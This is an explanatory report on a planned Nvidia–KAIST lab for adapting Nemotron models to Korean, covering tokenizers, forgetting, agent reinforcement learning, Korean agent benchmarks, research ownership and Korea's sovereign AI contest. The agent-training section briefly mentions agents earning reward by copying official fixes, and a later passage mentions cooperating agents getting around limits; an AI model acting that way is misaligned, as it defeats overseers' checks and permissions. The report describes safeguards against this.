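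Nemotron's tokenizer has about 131,000 entries, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). These have to cover all its languages and computer code, so the tokenizer presumably falls between these two extremes. A model would need almost six times as much computing to read the sentence as 46 tokens instead of eight, and a long Korean document would fill its memory that much sooner.

Researchers can add Korean tokens to the model's vocabulary. Each new token needs a row of numbers in the table used to process input and another in the table used to select output tokens. Each new row can start as the average of the rows for the smaller tokens that the new token replaces, and further training then adjusts it.

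How new tokens are chosen also matters. A simple method is to train a separate tokenizer on the new language and copy its tokens into the original. But many tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones step by step, so they may never produce a copied token if one of its steps is missing. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids this by continuing to train the original tokenizer on the new language. With Meta's Llama 2, this compressed Azerbaijani text up to 22 percent better than the simple method did, but made almost no difference for standard Arabic.

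Encoding text in fewer tokens does not guarantee a better model. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model further on one gigabyte of Nepali and one of English, with and without new tokens. For both models, the version without new tokens predicted unseen Nepali best. A gigabyte of Nepali may be too little to train the new tokens' embeddings as well as the old ones, and the extended versions would still process Nepali faster because it takes fewer tokens.

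*Optimizing Korean-Centric LLMs via Token Pruning* (2026) takes the opposite approach and deletes tokens for languages that a Korean user doesn't need. This saves memory, but Korean sentences still take as many tokens as before. Pruning would also save little memory on Nemotron, because each of Nano's two tables has about 350 million parameters, and even deleting both would shrink the model by only 2 percent.

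The joint lab would probably do best to keep Nemotron's tokenizer at first. A million samples may contain only about a billion tokens, and changing the vocabulary would make the model harder to combine with Nvidia's later models and software. A new vocabulary makes more sense if the lab later trains on tens of billions of Korean tokens, or if many people will use the model, since the tokens saved on each sentence would add up.

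### Continued pretraining and forgetting

In continued pretraining, researchers train an existing model to predict a large body of new text, so that Korean makes up more of what it has learned. Training Nemotron 3 Super on 100 billion tokens would cost only about $20,000 in computing at the December price of a B200.

The closest guide is *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which reports continued pretraining of both Nano and Super for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers relied more on questions and answers, worked reasoning, mathematics, code and texts paired with their translations than on ordinary web pages. They chose this mix to improve the models' abilities in the new languages while keeping the reasoning and programming skills from Nvidia's training. The joint lab's samples could serve the same purpose in Korean.

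Continued pretraining doesn't always help, even in the target language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) compared Japanese adaptations of existing models with the originals. Most adaptations did better in Japanese, but scores fell for two based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. A model that already handles a language well gains less from training on more text, but poorly chosen text can harm it just as much.

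Losses are more common elsewhere. In the Nepali experiment, every version of the Llama model got worse at English, although half the new text was English. *PACUTE* (2026), a study of Filipino, reports a much larger loss. After Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was trained further on Filipino text, its score on adding large numbers fell from 68.7 percent to between 14 and 18 percent. Random guessing among the four answers would give 25 percent, so the model may have lost some of its ability to handle the question format as well as the arithmetic. Its average score on the Filipino word tasks also fell.

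Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which includes Korean among its test cases, measures it with the model's loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse:

forgetting = average of (loss after training − loss before training) over the old subjects

For a model trained on Korean, the old subjects are English and code. If the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.1 in English and from 1.0 to 1.3 in code, forgetting would be the average increase, 0.2. The researchers froze different groups of parameters to locate the damage and traced it to the output-table rows for tokens that never appear in the new text. Training on Korean makes Korean tokens more likely and all others less likely, so the model gradually learns not to write English words or programming symbols, even if it retains what it learned about them.

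The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old kinds of data into the new. Jupiter-N, an adaptation of Nemotron 3 Super for Wales and the rest of the United Kingdom, relies heavily on it. Its training mix has about 712 million tokens. Recordings of an agent working at a command line make up 84 percent of them, while Welsh legislation, parliamentary proceedings and chat make up 6 percent, or 46 million. The developers evidently worried that improving the model's Welsh might make it a worse agent. The mix has about 116,000 samples, so the joint lab's planned million samples would be plenty for a similar project.

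### Post-training in Korean

Jupiter-N's developers skipped continued pretraining and went straight to post-training, which takes less compute and may be enough when the original model already knows the language. Post-training is less suitable for adding knowledge, because a few thousand examples can teach a model to answer a Korean customer politely but can't teach it Korean tax law.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone, in which a model practises and receives rewards, improved Korean reasoning less than English reasoning. In its early layers, the model in the study in effect translated Korean input into English. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does some of the time, so it helps less when the model seldom reasons well in Korean. This is an argument for Kim's order of work, in which the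 model learns from good Korean examples before reinforcement learning begins.

It is harder to say how much a full adaptation gains, because developers seldom publish the same Korean test before and after. The nearest thing is *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), on a model called Llama-3-Motif. It gives scores on KMMLU, a large multiple-choice test of Korean knowledge in subjects from the humanities to the natural sciences:

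| Model | KMMLU score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, before adaptation | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-Motif, 102 billion parameters | 64.7 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters, no Korean adaptation | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 64.1 |

A gain of ten points is large, but it can't all be attributed to Korean training, because the developers also enlarged the model by almost half. In the third row, a newer general model from China did practically as well with no special Korean training. All these models are now old, but the joint lab faces the same risk. If it spends a year adapting one Nemotron, the next may match the result as released. Good data stays useful for longer, since developers can reuse it with each new model.

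Other national projects already use Nemotron, more for its data than for its models. Nvidia's datasets account for at least 23 percent of the training tokens for the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). In Korea, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) cite Nemotron data, and *Motif 3* also cites Nvidia's reinforcement learning software.

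### Naver Cloud's head start

Naver Cloud was combining Nemotron's methods with Korean data before the joint lab began its own work. It joined the Nemotron Coalition in June, three months after Nvidia founded the group. According to ZDNet Korea's *네이버클라우드, 국내 기업 최초 엔비디아 AI 개발 연합체 참여* (2026), members supply data, practice environments, tests and expertise for models that Nvidia trains on its own cloud and will use as the basis of Nemotron 4.

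Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice-president for applied research, described the company's work with Naver Cloud in Seoul on November 9. iNews24's *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud shares training data, tasks and reinforcement-learning environments with the coalition. In return, it uses Nemotron's techniques, software and datasets, together with its own Korean and company data, to develop its HyperCLOVA X family of models. Nvidia and Naver Cloud are also researching how to run such models more efficiently.

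Neither company has published a comparison of HyperCLOVA X with and without Nemotron's methods, so their benefit is unknown. ZDNet Korea wrote in June that Naver's latest model reportedly outperformed a Nemotron model of the same size, but gave no scores. If that is right, Naver probably brings at least as much Korean expertise to the partnership as it receives.

A ten-person research group can't match Naver's search logs, shopping data and millions of Korean users, which limits what the joint lab can usefully add. But Naver has little reason to publish its best data or explain its failures. The lab can do both, which would help smaller Korean developers most.

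### How an agent learns from practice

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a short plan and a tool call, such as a database query. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model revises its plan, makes another call, and continues until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

Training usually begins with imitation. A capable model works through many tasks, and the new model learns to predict the text it wrote and the tools it called. Nvidia used about 370,000 such conversations for command-line work alone. It discarded attempts at software repairs that showed bad habits, such as editing a program without testing it, even if the repair succeeded.

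The agent then practices on tasks that a program can score. In software engineering tasks, it receives a faulty program and tries to repair it, with a limit of 200 turns for Ultra. Hidden tests check the repair, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Nvidia deleted later versions of each program from the practice computer and blocked attempts to download them, because an agent could otherwise earn the reward by copying the official repair.

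A single score of 1 or 0 says little about how good an attempt was for that particular task. Nvidia's method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, its average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The training algorithm makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. The advantages add up to zero, and each success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

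If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent with a 2 percent chance of success would fail all eight attempts 85 percent of the time. With 16 attempts, the number Nvidia used for Ultra, that falls to 72 percent but takes twice the computation. Practice tasks therefore have to be ones that the model solves sometimes but not always. For one round of programming practice, Nvidia removed every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500.

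The method also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, including mistakes in a successful attempt and good decisions in a failed one. Nvidia addressed this by training more than ten specialist models, for example in web search or office work, and using them as teachers. Ultra attempts a task, and the relevant teacher rates each token:

advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

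If the teacher gives the next token in a tool call a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives the token 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. The student therefore gets thousands of small corrections, one for each token, instead of a single score at the end.

Ultra's scores after each stage show which kinds of work gained the most:

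| Test | After imitation | After scored practice | After learning from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service (TauBench) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| Command-line work (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| Professional office work (GDPval) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |

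Scored practice greatly improved customer service but improved office work only a little. One likely reason is that a program can easily check whether an agent changed the right phone plan, but not whether a report or spreadsheet is good. Office work improved later, mostly because Nvidia first gave the student a small amount of training in imitating a strong model's completed office tasks. Learning from the teacher then raised the office work score to 46.7, compared with 35.3 without the imitation training.

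That result is the best available evidence on what a Korean office agent would need. Practice tasks alone would probably achieve little, so the lab would also have to collect or generate many complete examples of Korean office work. Kim's million samples would be more useful for this if they included tool calls and results as well as documents and conversations, but he has not said whether they will.

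The lab could not repeat Nvidia's procedure at full size, since reinforcement learning for Ultra ran on more than 3,000 GPUs. It could use Nano or Super instead, but the software would still take a lot of work. Of the software failures that Nvidia recorded during reinforcement learning, 56 percent came from the program that generated the agents' text, and 36 percent came from the tools and the isolated computers on which the agents practiced.

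### Why long tasks fail

An agent can be good at every step and still fail at most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent and all necessary, then:

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will get all 50 steps of a task right 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To raise that to 90 percent, it would have to get each step right about 99.8 percent of the time, which means one error in 500 steps instead of one in 50.

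| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

In real tasks, the steps depend on one another. An agent that notices an error can go back and correct it, and catching half its errors would improve an agent that is 98 percent reliable at each step as much as raising that reliability to 99 percent. But an error can also spread to later steps. If the agent picks the wrong customer at step three, it may carry out the next 47 steps correctly but for the wrong person. Training in checking and recovery is therefore at least as valuable as training in individual steps.

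This also explains why small weaknesses in Korean matter more for agents than for chatbots. A model that misreads one Korean sentence in 100 will seem fluent as a chatbot, but as an agent that reads 50 sentences per task, it will misread at least one in about 40 percent of tasks.

### Tests of agents in Korean

Most Korean tests still require only a single answer from a model. *KITE* (2025) measures how well models follow Korean instructions and leaves practical applications for later work. *KLEAR* (2026) turns 165 existing Korean questions into 287 that reflect the demands of different applications, and tests eight models on them, including the Korean K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open. The models reason step by step and then answer, without using tools or changing anything.

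The most informative test of Korean agents is *K-BrowseComp*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at KAIST. They had native speakers write 300 questions that an agent can answer only by combining information from several Korean web pages. One question refers to a poem in the June 2018 practice exam for university entrance and asks for the title of the 13th poem in its author's tenth collection. Every question has at least four steps or conditions and one short answer that won't change.

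Each model had one attempt per question and could make ten searches:

| Model | Developer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Google | 23.3% |
| K-EXAONE | LG | 10.3% |
| A.X 4.0 | SK Telecom | 5.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | Naver | 2.3% |

The Korean models evidently did not fail for lack of Korean. Kakao's Kanana 2 produced so many malformed tool calls that it has no score. SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, developed from a Qwen model with extra Korean training, typically stopped after one or two searches. Naver's model searched about as much as others but rarely reached a proper final answer. K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, scored below a Gemma model about an eighth its size because it lost track of the person or place it was looking for. Adapting Nemotron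 to Korean would not by itself prevent any of these failures.

Lee and colleagues also reported that many errors came after the agent had found useful pages. In one case, it settled on a plausible television drama too early and then looked only for evidence that fitted it. More searching helped little. With 20 searches instead of ten on a sample of 100 questions, K-EXAONE's score rose from 12 to 16 percent and Gemma's fell from 29 to 28.

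GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored over 83 percent on the original English BrowseComp, but those results come from different set-ups, so the gap can't be attributed to Korean alone. Four Korean speakers, given 30 minutes per question and no AI, answered only one of 30 questions from the main set, so an agent with a low score could still be useful for ordinary searches. The tested models, which did not include Nemotron, date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

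The questions also lean towards popular culture, with 36 percent on entertainment and media. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) adds a different kind of search, in which an agent has to find every item that meets some condition. Both tests use the public web, and the agent never logs in, opens a company's files, fills in a form or deals with a customer who changes their mind.

*J-tau* (2026) is a fully localised Japanese version of a test in which an agent talks to a customer and uses tools to resolve the request. A Korean counterpart would be an excellent project for the joint lab. The lab could also use it to train agents, because the software that scores the test can score practice attempts too.

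### A disputed invoice, from start to finish

Suppose a buyer at a machine-parts maker in Changwon, an industrial city in the south-east, tells the company's agent that last month's bearing invoice looks wrong and asks it to check. The company had ordered 1,000 bearings at 12,000 won each.

| Step | What the agent does | Where Korea matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the message and works out which supplier the buyer means | Language: Korean often omits the subject, and "please check" may also mean "please sort it out" |
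| 2 | Finds the order and the tax invoice, which is for 13.2 million won including 10 percent tax | Local software: the accounting system has Korean field names and may have no connection for agents |
| 3 | Opens the warehouse's inspection report and finds that 50 bearings were rusty and went back | Local software: the report is in HWP, the format of a Korean word processor, with the figure in a table |
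| 4 | Calculates that the company owes 12.54 million won for 950 bearings, or 660,000 won less | None |
| 5 | Drafts a request for a corrective tax invoice of minus 660,000 won | Language and local rules: the tone must suit a long-standing supplier, and the form must suit the tax office |
| 6 | Sends the draft to the buyer for approval | Permissions: the agent may write to colleagues but not to suppliers |
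| 7 | Checks the corrective invoice when it arrives and prepares the payment for the finance team | Permissions: the agent may read invoices and prepare payments, but not release them |

The arithmetic in step 4 is trivial for any current model, but finding the three numbers and knowing what a Korean company does with the result are difficult. A model trained mainly on American office work might ask the supplier for a credit note in cheerful, English-style Korean. If the seven steps take 30 tool calls and each is 98 percent reliable, the agent will finish the job correctly about 55 percent of the time.

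Researchers could train an agent on this task in a copy of the company's systems filled with invented data. After each attempt, a program would check that the draft asks for 660,000 won from the right supplier and that no payment has gone out. Another model or a person would have to judge the tone. The researchers could generate thousands of variants by changing the products, prices and reasons for the dispute. Some variants would include a correct invoice so that the agent doesn't learn to dispute every invoice.

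The accounting system would be the hardest part to imitate well. Companies configure such software differently, and an agent trained on a tidy copy may struggle with a real system that has 20 years of unused fields. The lab would need an industrial partner for this, as it does for its industry data.

Small models can handle some of an agent's steps. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 3.5 Decision in mid-December, an 8-billion-parameter model that sorts requests, picks tools and decides when to pass a problem to a larger model or a person, 凤凰网 reported. In the invoice task, a small model could classify the message as a billing question and pass the inspection report to a larger one, though each handover adds a step that can go wrong.

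The agent needs to read orders and invoices, so it should have access to those but not to personnel files. A person should approve any action that is hard to undo. Cohen warned in Seoul that several agents working together can get around limits that would hold for each one alone, so a company has to consider their combined access. The company should also keep a record of what each agent opened and changed, so that if the supplier disputes the 660,000 won, the buyer can trace the figure back to the inspection report.

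## Deciding who owns and controls the results

In November 2026, the joint lab had not yet decided who would own its results or which companies it would work with, EconoTimes reported. Neither partner appears to have announced anything on either question since. Nvidia did not mention patents, licences or publication in its July release, although it promised a pipeline from research "to enterprise and national AI deployments". A hospital or ministry that wants to deploy one of the lab's models will need to know who can license it.

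The gap does little harm while the lab has nothing to release. But ownership is easier to agree on before anyone knows which results are valuable, and funded students need to know whether they may publish their work and take their code to their next job.

### What the contract has to settle

Research contracts usually separate what each side brings from what the two produce together. Nvidia would keep Nemotron and its software, KAIST would keep its researchers' earlier work, and the two would negotiate over new results.

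| Subject | Terms that favour KAIST and other developers | Terms that favour Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | KAIST owns its researchers' inventions and can license them to anyone | Nvidia owns them, or has first claim to an exclusive licence |
| Model parameters | The lab publishes them under an open licence | Nvidia decides whether and when to release them |
| Datasets | Anyone may use, change and pass on the data | Nvidia gets the data early, or users may train on it but not share it |
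| Code | Open source, with permission to use related patents | Nvidia adds the code to its own products and keeps it closed |
| Right to publish | The researchers decide | Nvidia must consent |
| Review before publication | A short, fixed period for protecting secrets and filing patents | A long or renewable period, for any reason |
| After year five | Licences continue, and students keep their support until they graduate | Access to results ends with the funding |

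Many agreements fall between the two columns. In a common compromise, the university keeps the patents and the company gets a free, non-exclusive licence.

Joint ownership can work badly for a university. Suppose a KAIST student and an Nvidia engineer invent a better way to filter Korean text, and their employers share the patent equally. Under Korean law, each owner can use the invention freely but, unless they agree otherwise, needs the other's consent to license it. Nvidia could build the filter into its software. KAIST sells no software, so it would earn nothing from the patent unless Nvidia let it license the filter to a company such as Naver. American law lets either owner grant ordinary licences without the other's consent. The partners could avoid the problem by giving each other consent in advance.

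Parameters and synthetic data are harder to own. Copyright protects creative work by people, so it may not cover numbers that a training algorithm produced or documents that a model wrote. Korean law gives database producers a separate right for five years. In practice, whoever holds the files controls them until they are public, so the partners need to agree on who can copy them and who decides whether to release them.

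Open code can also be covered by patents. Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, includes permission to use the contributors' patents, but some shorter licences don't mention patents. Under one of those, a start-up could legally copy the lab's filtering program and still infringe the patent on the method.

A manufacturer that shares its maintenance records with the lab will probably want a say over any dataset or model made from them, since a model can memorise parts of its training text. If the lab signs industry partners before setting its own terms, each may negotiate a different exception.

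### Publication and the end of the money

Companies commonly ask to see a paper about 30 days before submission, and ask for more time if they want to file a patent. The request is reasonable because publishing early can prevent the owner from getting a European patent. Korea and the United States give inventors a year to file after publishing, but Europe generally doesn't. For a student, though, a 90-day delay can mean missing a conference and waiting months for the next one.

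A veto over publication would be far more serious. KAIST researchers have helped show that Korean models do badly at searching the web. If the lab's researchers found that Nemotron wrote worse Korean than Alibaba's Qwen, or that another company's chips ran agents more cheaply, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to block the paper. The contract should limit Nvidia's review to confidential information and patents, and let the researchers submit a paper if Nvidia misses the review deadline.

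When the initial term ends after year five, copying the results from the cloud companies' machines would be easy. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running and improving the model would be harder without those machines. Patents can last 20 years, datasets will still need corrections, and a student who starts in year four will probably still be writing a thesis.

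### The MIT-IBM lab as a comparison

IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published more about their arrangements when they announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in September 2017. IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years, or $24 million a year, compared with an average of $60 million a year for the joint lab at KAIST.

Each institution supplied one co-chair, and the two were to invite MIT researchers and IBM scientists to propose joint projects. The announcement committed the lab's scientists to publishing their work and contributing to open-source releases. It also set a goal of encouraging MIT's professors and students to start companies to sell the lab's inventions. Other companies, including Samsung, later joined as members.

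IBM and MIT did not say in the announcement how they would divide patents. MIT's general policy is to own inventions its people make in sponsored research and offer the sponsor a licence. By the table's criteria, the published terms lean towards the university on publication and code, while IBM gained influence through its co-chair and its scientists' work on the projects.

Nvidia and KAIST have named a head for their lab, but they haven't explained how it will choose projects or promised that its researchers can publish. They could do both without revealing any commercial terms. The mechanical engineers' Nvidia centre at KAIST has at least announced a steering committee, as 정 reported, but it hasn't announced any ownership terms.

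### How company money affects research

A good contract limits what a sponsor can forbid, but it has less effect on which questions researchers choose when one kind of work comes with free computing.

The best evidence on funding comes from outside AI. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) linked research grants at 22 American universities to patents, publications and careers, and followed researchers whose narrow field had suffered a large, temporary cut in federal funding. Private money replaced part of the loss. The researchers published less and patented more, and companies were more likely to own the additional patents. The researchers didn't control the cuts, so this is stronger evidence than simply comparing professors with and without company money. But public funding fell as private funding rose, so their effects are hard to separate. The joint lab adds private support,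 and there is no sign that KAIST is losing public money because of it.

Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2011), in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity*, studied German professors of science and engineering. Those who got a larger share of their budgets from industry later published fewer papers, and those papers had less influence, but other inventors cited their patents more. Professors who already preferred applied work may simply have attracted more company money.

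Studies of AI itself mostly measure the presence of companies, which is easier to observe than their funding:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues (2020), *A Narrowing of AI Research?* | Topics of AI papers on a large preprint server | Work involving companies covered a narrower range of topics and favoured methods that need much data and computing |
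| Birhane and colleagues (2022), *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* | 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences | The share with a company author rose from 24 to 55 percent in ten years; 15 percent of the papers linked their work to a social need |
| Abdalla and colleagues (2023), *The Elephant in the Room* | 78,187 papers on language processing and 701 authors' CVs | Company presence grew by 180 percent from 2017 to 2022, and a few companies dominated |

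None of these studies shows that companies caused the change. The companies may have moved into topics that were already popular. Highly cited papers are also a poor guide to ordinary research. Abdalla and colleagues did find that the leading companies supported academics through grants and internships, much as Nvidia plans to do at KAIST. Nobody appears to have measured how a large gift of computing power affects a single university department.

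The bigger risk at KAIST is probably that good researchers will drift towards projects that need many GPUs, rather than that Nvidia will suppress papers. A researcher who might have designed a smaller model, or a method that works on cheap hardware, has less reason to do so when computing is free. KAIST could check for this shift by comparing the topics of funded researchers with those of similar colleagues at the AI school, before and after the lab began.

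### Kim's promise and Nvidia's licences

Hyunwoo Kim cares more about the lab's work helping all Korean developers than about keeping foreign competitors out. "A healthy forest needs different kinds of trees growing together," he said of Nemotron and other models, according to Jie.

Nvidia's licences mostly allow this. The first version of OpenMDW, Nemotron's licence, places no restrictions on what users do with a model's output. If that still holds in the current version, the lab can release text generated by Nemotron for use in training any other model. OpenAI, by contrast, forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

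However, the lab needs to check the terms of each Nvidia dataset separately. The Korean personas are free to use with any model, but Nvidia has released some of its large pretraining collections under a separate agreement for model training. Much of its newer data also contains text generated by other companies' models, and those companies' terms may apply too. If the lab mixes such material into its million samples, it may lose the right to publish them as freely as Kim intends.

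Korean developers have no right to the results yet, either. Kim stated his aim while the ownership terms were still open, and Nvidia has made no similar promise about the lab's patents or code. The Korean government handled this better in its own model programme. 최 reported that, to take part, each team had to hand over all the data it acquired with the programme's data budget. Two public agencies then checked the data's quality, screened it for personal and harmful content, and removed anything with a restrictive licence before releasing it. The joint lab could put a similar clause in its contract.

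I think Kim has the better argument on competitors, even though open data will help OpenAI and Alibaba too. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April, according to a column in ZDNet Korea, and better Korean could bring it more. But a million unfiltered samples would cost a large foreign company only a few thousand dollars to generate, so keeping the lab's set secret would hardly slow it down. A Korean start-up without staff to check the samples would lose much more. Secrecy makes more sense for factory records or other material that foreign companies can't reproduce.

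### The government's independent models

The aim of sovereign AI is for a country to be able to build and run important AI systems with resources it controls. The Korean government's main attempt at this is the independent AI foundation model project, a contest it launched in June 2025. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the project's original target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

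The government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Naver Cloud and NC AI went out at the first evaluation in January 2026. The government then changed its rules to admit another team and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up, in February. The second evaluation eliminated Motif in August, although its model did best on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an international testing company:

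| Team | Model | Index score | Result in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The index behind that ranking counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The other 75 came from a Korean test (15), a panel of ten outside experts (35), the heads of 49 AI start-ups (15) and 185 members of the public (10). 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that SK Telecom came first in the Korean test and with the start-ups, while LG came first with the experts and the public. Upstage advanced without winning any category.

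Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores. It complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Giving the index a quarter of the weight would produce that drop. Motif had a better case on the expert panel and the user tests, because the ministry did not publish each team's scores or explain why an apparently stronger model had done worse. The ministry gave weaker usability as the main reason. Some people had also suspected teams of tuning their models to the index. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

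The remaining teams each get about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for the second half of 2026. 안 reported a value of 40 billion won per team, or about $29 million for six months. The joint lab's expected $50 million of computing a year is almost as much as the government gives each team at that rate.

The ministry will choose two finalists in the third evaluation, in February 2027. It plans to adjust the criteria as the technology changes and give more attention to agents, difficult reasoning and programming, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026). The joint lab's first data will probably come too late for this round.

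It is now less clear what the finalists will receive. In October the ministry announced a separate programme for the most advanced models, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) of public money and matching private investment. It plans to invite bids once parliament passes the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). ZDNet Korea reported that the two finalists would still receive GPUs as planned. But in the question-and-answer session printed in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung was still considering whether to support them in the same way.

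Ryu thought competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and hoped to come close to China's best models. Electronic Times described a more ambitious goal of surpassing open models from companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Ryu also said the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investment, so Nvidia's possible role in the new programme is also undecided.

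Some experts doubt that Korea needs both programmes. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports the view of Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, that companies and public bodies would probably prefer the more advanced model once one existed. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied to such doubts in a Facebook post quoted by Nam. He wrote that many industries need a model that suits their budget, security and speed requirements, and that it doesn't have to be huge. The joint lab's plan for industry data fits Bae's view better than Lee Seong-yeob's.

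### How much of a Korean model can be foreign?

The first evaluation set off a public dispute over the ministry's standard for independence. Naver Cloud's model processed images with a component whose parameters came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver defended this as a sensible use of proven technology and said that the core of the model was its own. The ministry disqualified it, explaining that teams could use open-source designs but at least had to start with fresh parameters and do the training themselves. Upstage, accused of deriving its model from a Chinese one, publicly showed its training records to rebut the claim.

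A team that copies a finished component doesn't learn how to make it and may be unable to repair it. But almost every modern model borrows published designs, and a team that refuses a good open component may have to use scarce GPUs to repeat someone else's work. The ministry's rule, which draws the line at parameters, is easier to check than a general test of originality, though passing it shows little about how much a team understands.

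In the second evaluation, the expert panel checked a minimum standard of independence alongside its scoring, 서 reported. If the January rule still applies, different uses of Nvidia's work would have different consequences:

- A team can train on Nvidia's GPUs with Nvidia's software. All three remaining teams receive Nvidia GPUs from the government.
- A team can train on Nvidia's data and use its published methods. SK Telecom's report on A.X K2 cites Nemotron data, and that model passed. LG also planned to use Nemotron datasets for its EXAONE models, according to 장 (2026), in *젠슨 황 만난 LG·SKT·업스테이지…독자 AI 2차전 변수될까*.
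- A team can't enter a Korean version of Nemotron as its independent model, because the training would start from Nvidia's parameters.

Learning directly from a foreign model is harder to classify. A team could start with newly initialised parameters, then train its model to match a Nemotron model's predictions for each token. This would satisfy the January rule as worded, but much of the model's behaviour would come from Nvidia's. Synthetic data raises the same question to a lesser degree, since Google's Gemma generated the text in Nvidia's Korean personas. The ministry could tighten the rule for the third evaluation, as it was still discussing the criteria with the teams in October.

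Kim's order of work therefore suits the national programme. All the teams can probably use the joint lab's data without risking their eligibility, but a Korean Nemotron would compete with their models and could not replace them in the contest.

In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Choi Byung-ho of Korea University says sovereign AI should fit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs. An adapted Nemotron running in a Korean data centre might meet this wider definition and still fail the ministry's test.

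### The argument that the lab strengthens sovereign AI

Control over AI involves data, trained models, hardware and skills, and a country can have some of these without the others. One test of each is what Korea could still do if Nvidia ended the collaboration tomorrow. KAIST's president, Bae Chung-sik, presented the lab to Kim as the start of a global research hub representing Korea. His view has the strongest support on data and skills.

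The argument's first premise is that the lab will produce data that Korean developers need and can keep. Korean text is scarce, and LG has already used Nvidia's personas, according to Kim. Nvidia can't take back copies of a dataset once it is public under a permanent open licence. However, the lab has neither the data nor a licence yet, and the government already obtains data from its own teams. But the lab has promised to concentrate on filtering, where the existing Korean collections seem weakest.

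The argument also assumes that people will learn skills that remain useful without Nvidia. Judging Korean text, designing fair tests and building practice tasks for agents are all skills that carry over to other companies' models and chips. Experience in tuning programs for Nvidia's processors carries over less well, and Nvidia may hire some of the best researchers itself. The assumption is plausible, but the lab has no results to support it.

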